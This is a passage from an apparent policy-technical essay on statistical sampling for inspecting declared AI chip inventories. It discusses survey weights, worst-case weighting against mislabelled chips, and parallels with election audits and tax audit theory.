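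This correction is wrong because a chip's weight has to reflect its chance of selection. That chance was 30 in 400,000, based on the chip's label when inspectors drew the sample, and finding out its true model afterwards does not change it. If 4,444 of the newest chips are among the older ones, a sample of 30 will include a third of a chip on average. Counting each one found as 13,333 chips gives the correct average of 4,444. Counting each as 1,333 gives an average of 444, which leaves out nine-tenths of the falsely declared chips.

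Inspectors should therefore record the chip's true model but keep its original weight. Krapavickaitė shows that this leaves the estimated overall total the same as if nobody had reassigned any units. Inspectors can also estimate how many of the newest chips the country has by adding up those they found across all the samples, giving each chip the weight of the stratum they drew it from.

Survey statisticians often accept some bias to get a more stable estimate. *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods*, which deals with French business surveys, describes this choice as a compromise. Estimators that keep the original weights have virtually no bias but can be very unstable, while changing the weights or the reported values makes them more stable at the risk of bias.

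- Zardetto wrote *smooth.strat.jump*, a function in a survey software package, which gives a stratum jumper the average weight of the units now in its true stratum. For the misplaced chip, this is about 1,400. The manual warns that the resulting estimates may no longer be unbiased.
- The Census Bureau often changes only the weight of the problem business. It guesses what share of the businesses represented by that one have grown in the same way, and frequently uses a third. With this rule, the misplaced chip's weight would be about 5,300, and it would add 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 30,000. On average, the inspectors would then find a third of the hidden computing power.
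- INSEE uses "winsorization", which sets a limit on how much any one unit can add to the total and reduces the values or weights of those above it.

These methods are reasonable for measuring retail sales, since a shop doesn't grow in order to exploit its survey weight, but they are risky for chip inspections. A party that knew inspectors would give less weight to surprising finds could hide more chips before the estimate showed a problem.

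Favre-Martinoz and Deroyon distinguish unusual units that are unique from those that probably have counterparts elsewhere in the population. Only a unique unit can have a weight of 1, because it represents only itself. The misplaced chip could be one clerk's mistake or one of 4,444 false entries. Inspectors would learn more by checking another 300 older chips than by adjusting the weight, because the new sample has a 96% chance of including at least one false entry if there are 4,444, and will include none if the first was the only one.

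### Newest chips listed as older ones

For detection, the 30 checks on older chips are far too few. A party that wants to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents by listing newest chips as older ones needs 10,000/2.25, or about 4,444 false entries. These make up 1.1% of the class, so 30 checks include at least one of them about 28% of the time:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{4{,}444}{400{,}000}\right)^{30}\approx 0.28$$

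Even this assumes that every check reveals the chip's true model. An inspector who only confirms that the chip is present won't notice that the declared model is wrong, because the serial number matches and the chip is in its rack. A timed calculation doesn't help either, because it shows that a chip is at least as fast as declared, and inspectors here need to know that it is no faster.

The original plan gave inspectors a 95% chance of detecting the same loss if the party removed correctly labeled chips from the newest class. Falsely labeling those chips as older cuts the chance to 28%, because the plan samples older chips at a tenth of the rate for the newest ones. That lower rate is safe only if the chips declared as older really are old.

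### Weighting each entry by the most it could conceal

Inspectors can fix this by replacing the declared rating in the sample-size formula with the most computing power that a false entry could conceal. An entry for a newest-generation chip can conceal 2.5 H100-equivalents, if the chip is missing. An entry for an H100 can conceal 1 if the chip is missing, or 1.5 if it is really a newest-generation chip. An entry for an older chip can conceal 0.25 if the chip is missing, or 2.25 if it is really a newest-generation chip.

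| Declared class | Most an entry could conceal | Checks: original plan | Checks: worst-case weights | Sampling rate: original plan | Sampling rate: worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 2.5 | 150 | 150 | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| H100 | 1.5 | 120 | 180 | 0.030% | 0.045% |
| Older | 2.25 | 30 | 270 | 0.0075% | 0.0675% |
| Total | | 300 | 600 | | |

The number of checks doubles, and 240 of the extra 300 go to the older chips. The highest sampling rate was ten times the lowest in the original plan and is now less than twice the lowest.

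The next table shows the chance of detecting each way of hiding or removing 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming every check reveals whether the chip is present and which model it is.

| What the party does | Chips involved | Detection: original plan | Detection: worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists newest chips as older | 4,444 | 28% | 95% |
| Lists newest chips as H100s | 6,667 | 87% | 95% |
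| Lists H100s as older | 13,333 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Removes newest chips | 4,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Removes H100s | 10,000 | 95% | 99% |
| Removes older chips | 40,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Combining these tactics does not help the party. Suppose it hides half the amount by listing 2,222 of the newest chips as older ones and takes the other half by removing 2,000 correctly labeled newest chips. Inspectors would miss each part about 22% of the time and both parts about 5% of the time.

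Worst-case weights also make the estimate less variable. With 270 checks on the older class, each newest-class chip found there adds about 3,300 H100-equivalents to the estimate instead of 30,000. If 4,444 entries are false, the standard error falls from about 17,000 to about 5,700.

The new plan's weights of 1.5 and 2.25 assume that a mislabeled chip is still in its rack. If a party lists one of the newest chips as an H100 and also removes it, the false entry hides the loss of 2.5 H100-equivalents. The party would then need only 4,000 false entries, and the 180 checks on H100s would detect them only about 84% of the time. To allow for this, inspectors would have to give every entry a weight of 2.5 and make 750 checks at one rate across the whole inventory, the same as if they had not sorted it by class.

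Whether inspectors need to go that far depends on outside records. A party that can remove a chip without leaving a trace could leave it off the list, and no sample from the list would detect this. It has a reason to enter the chip under a false class only if someone else knows how many chips it has. If the manufacturer knows this and also how many of each model it sold, inspectors could find the missing newest chips by comparing sales with declared totals for each model. The 600-check plan therefore seems a reasonable compromise where good sales records exist, and 750 checks would be safer where they do not.

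### Worst cases in election audits

Election auditors have a closely related problem. They draw ballots at random using a "ballot manifest", a list of the containers and the number of ballots in each, which may be wrong. For example, auditors might look for the 142nd ballot in a container and find only 140.

Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, propose that auditors treat a ballot they cannot find as the worst one possible. When comparing paper ballots with the machine's records, auditors assume that the missing ballot would have shown a two-vote error in the winner's favor, the largest error one ballot can cause. *SOBA* (2011), an earlier audit design, treats a record that matches no ballot the same way. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this keeps the audit at least as cautious as it would be with a perfect list of ballots (the manifest).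 Auditors need to make this assumption only about ballots they draw and cannot find, not about every ballot missing from the manifest. If the manifest is accurate and complete, the rule adds no work.

Their method can account for ballots that are missing from the list if auditors know the maximum number that voters could have cast. The auditors add blank entries until the list reaches that number, and treat any blank entry they draw as a worst-case ballot. Chip inspectors could do the same with sales records. Suppose the records allow for 400 more of the newest chips than the country has declared. Inspectors add 400 blank entries, sample them at the newest class's rate of 0.075%, and count any they draw as missing chips. They have a 26% chance of drawing at least one, the same as their chance of detecting the removal of 400 declared chips. A party could avoid that risk by explaining the difference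 beforehand. Bañuelos and Stark say their method does not help without an upper limit on the total, "but we doubt any method could".

Bañuelos and Stark apply the worst case after the draw, to ballots that auditors failed to find, whereas chip inspectors would use worst-case weights before the draw to set sampling rates. Higgins and colleagues also work out the worst case in advance, by calculating the largest error each batch of ballots could contain. Suppose a precinct counted 500 ballots and reported 300 votes for the winner and 200 for the runner-up. If all 500 were really for the runner-up, the reported winner trailed by 500 votes instead of leading by 100, so the count overstated the winner's lead by 600. The calculation then places as much error as possible in the batches that could contain the most, because an audit is more likely to miss errors concentrated in fewer batches.

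Higgins and colleagues compare this to a shoplifter who wants to steal goods of at least a certain value with the smallest chance of getting caught. The shoplifter looks for valuable, poorly guarded items, and under the original chip plan, a chip of the newest generation listed as an older one is such an item. Worst-case weights allocate inspection effort to each entry in proportion to the most it could be worth.

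Election research also suggests how to look for chips that are missing from the list. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, warn that even slight errors in the manifest can invalidate the audit of a close election. Preventing these errors by counting every ballot by hand can take more work than the audit itself. They propose that officials make a rough but trustworthy estimate of each batch's size, for example by weighing it, and compare this with the voting machines' more precise but untrusted count. Officials then hand-count a random sample of batches, choosing larger batches more often. For California, with a 3% margin, they calculate that the method would cut the total time of one common type of audit by a factor of about 438.

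Chip inspectors could compare declared totals with a rough estimate from sales records or a site's power use, then count every chip in a few randomly chosen rooms. Another idea from the same paper is to pick a physical ballot first and then look up its record. An inspector could likewise pick a chip in a server room and ask for its entry. If 1% of the chips in declared rooms had no entry, 300 random picks would find at least one 95% of the time.

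Picking chips in the room cannot replace sampling from the list, because a chip picked in the room is always present and cannot show that another is missing. Fuller and colleagues describe a related weakness in election audits. If several ballots carry the same identifier, some records on the list may match no ballot, and auditors who start from the ballots will never find those records.

### What tax authorities do about low reports

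Tax authorities also have to decide how closely to check what people declare about themselves. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) reviews models in which the authority announces its audit policy before people file their returns. In these models, under fairly strict assumptions, including that taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the authority raises the most revenue by auditing reports below a certain income with a fixed probability and not auditing any higher reports.

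Auditing people who report little income deters people with higher incomes from filing low reports. In chip inspections, declaring an older chip is like reporting a low income, and inspectors check these entries mainly because the chip might actually be a newer one. If they knew that every declared chip was present and worried only about understated models, the worst-case weights would be zero for the newest class, 1.5 for H100s and 2.25 for older chips. The sampling rate would then fall as the declared rating rose, as it does in the tax model. The newest class still needs its 150 checks because its chips might be missing. Taxes have no equivalent problem, since few people gain by reporting income they don't have.

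In the tax model, the authority must audit low reports with probability 1/(1 + θ) to deter evasion, where θ is the ratio of the penalty to the unpaid tax. Andreoni and colleagues give a penalty of 75% for civil fraud in the United States, so the required probability is 57%. The country audited only 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. Chip inspectors can deter false labels with much lower sampling rates than the model requires, because a taxpayer can cheat with one false return but a party needs thousands of false entries to hide a goal quantity.

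The tax models also show why inspectors have to commit to their plan. When the policy works, people with incomes below the cut-off report honestly, so audits of them find nothing. The 240 extra checks on older chips would likewise find nothing if they deterred false labels, and after a few years someone would probably propose cutting them to save money. Andreoni and colleagues describe one outcome, for an authority that cannot commit to a policy, in which every taxpayer underreports by the same amount. An agreement should therefore fix the sampling rates for older chips in its text rather than leave them to the inspectorate's annual budget.

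Tax authorities often sort taxpayers into audit classes by source of income or approximate income, and apply a different rule to each class. A cut-off rule favors the higher earners in each class. Andreoni and colleagues credit the economist Suzanne Scotchmer with showing in 1987 that the overall tax burden can still be progressive if the authority uses many classes, each with its own cut-off. This depends on how well the authority can assign people to classes, and taxpayers may influence their own assignment if it is based on what they report.

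In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found an unusual concentration of firms reporting just under that amount and concluded that the firms do this to avoid stricter enforcement. If the sampling rate in a chip inspection plan drops tenfold between classes, operators would be similarly tempted to declare chips in the class that is sampled less. Worst-case weights reduce this temptation by making the rates more alike.

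### Is it worth doubling the number of checks?

An inspectorate could object that 600 checks cost twice as much as 300, and that most of the extra money would go to inspecting old chips. The checks would also take longer, since inspectors would have to identify each chip's model as well as read its serial number.

The original plan needed few checks partly because inspectors took every label as true. Sorting by performance class reduced the number of checks from 750 to 300, a saving of 450. Sorting still helps if inspectors allow for false labels, but it saves only 150 checks.

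An inspectorate that can make only 300 checks should still use the worst-case proportions. With 75 checks on the newest class, 90 on H100s and 135 on older chips, it would have at least a 78% chance of detecting that a goal quantity had been hidden or removed by any method in the second table. The original division of the same 300 checks gives a 95% chance of detecting missing chips but only a 28% chance of detecting newest chips listed as older ones. A party that knew the plan would choose to mislabel chips, so 78% is the better guarantee.

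Better evidence about labels could also reduce the number of checks needed. If sales records or an obvious difference in hardware ruled out the newest chips being in the other two classes, an entry for an H100 could conceal at most 1 H100-equivalent and an entry for an older chip at most 0.75. The plan would then need 150, 120 and 90 checks, or 360 in total. Reliable sales records could therefore save up to 240 checks per inspection, so the inspectorate has good reason to pay for them where the manufacturer is independent of the inspected government.

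### Alarms from clerical errors

More checks also mean more false alarms. If 0.1% of entries gave the wrong class by mistake, a sample of 300 would include at least one such error in about 26% of inspections, and a sample of 600 in about 45%. With error rates of 5% to 10%, like those in business surveys, 600 checks would find 30 to 60 wrong entries each time, and inspectors could not pick out a deliberate violation among them.

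If inspectors ignored single errors, as they might with missing chips, they would need about 950 checks instead of 600. Following up with a sample of 300 chips in the same class would take fewer checks, because inspectors would need it only when an entry looked wrong. If 0.1% of entries are wrong by mistake, the follow-up has a 26% chance of finding another wrong entry, compared with 96% if the party has made 4,444 false entries. Finding several more would make an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

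Inspectors can also disregard errors that conceal nothing. If an operator confuses two models with the same rating, it should correct the register, but the country's declared computing power stays the same. A wrong building number matters more because inspectors may be unable to find the chip, though a short search and a signed correction should usually resolve it. Only errors that understate a chip's power or leave a chip unaccounted for need to count toward the alarm.

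Most honest errors are best corrected before the inspection. An agreement could give operators a few weeks to check their own records and correct them without penalty, as long as this period ends before inspectors draw the sample. If operators could still make corrections after learning which serial numbers inspectors had chosen, a party could fix only those few hundred entries and leave thousands of false ones in place.
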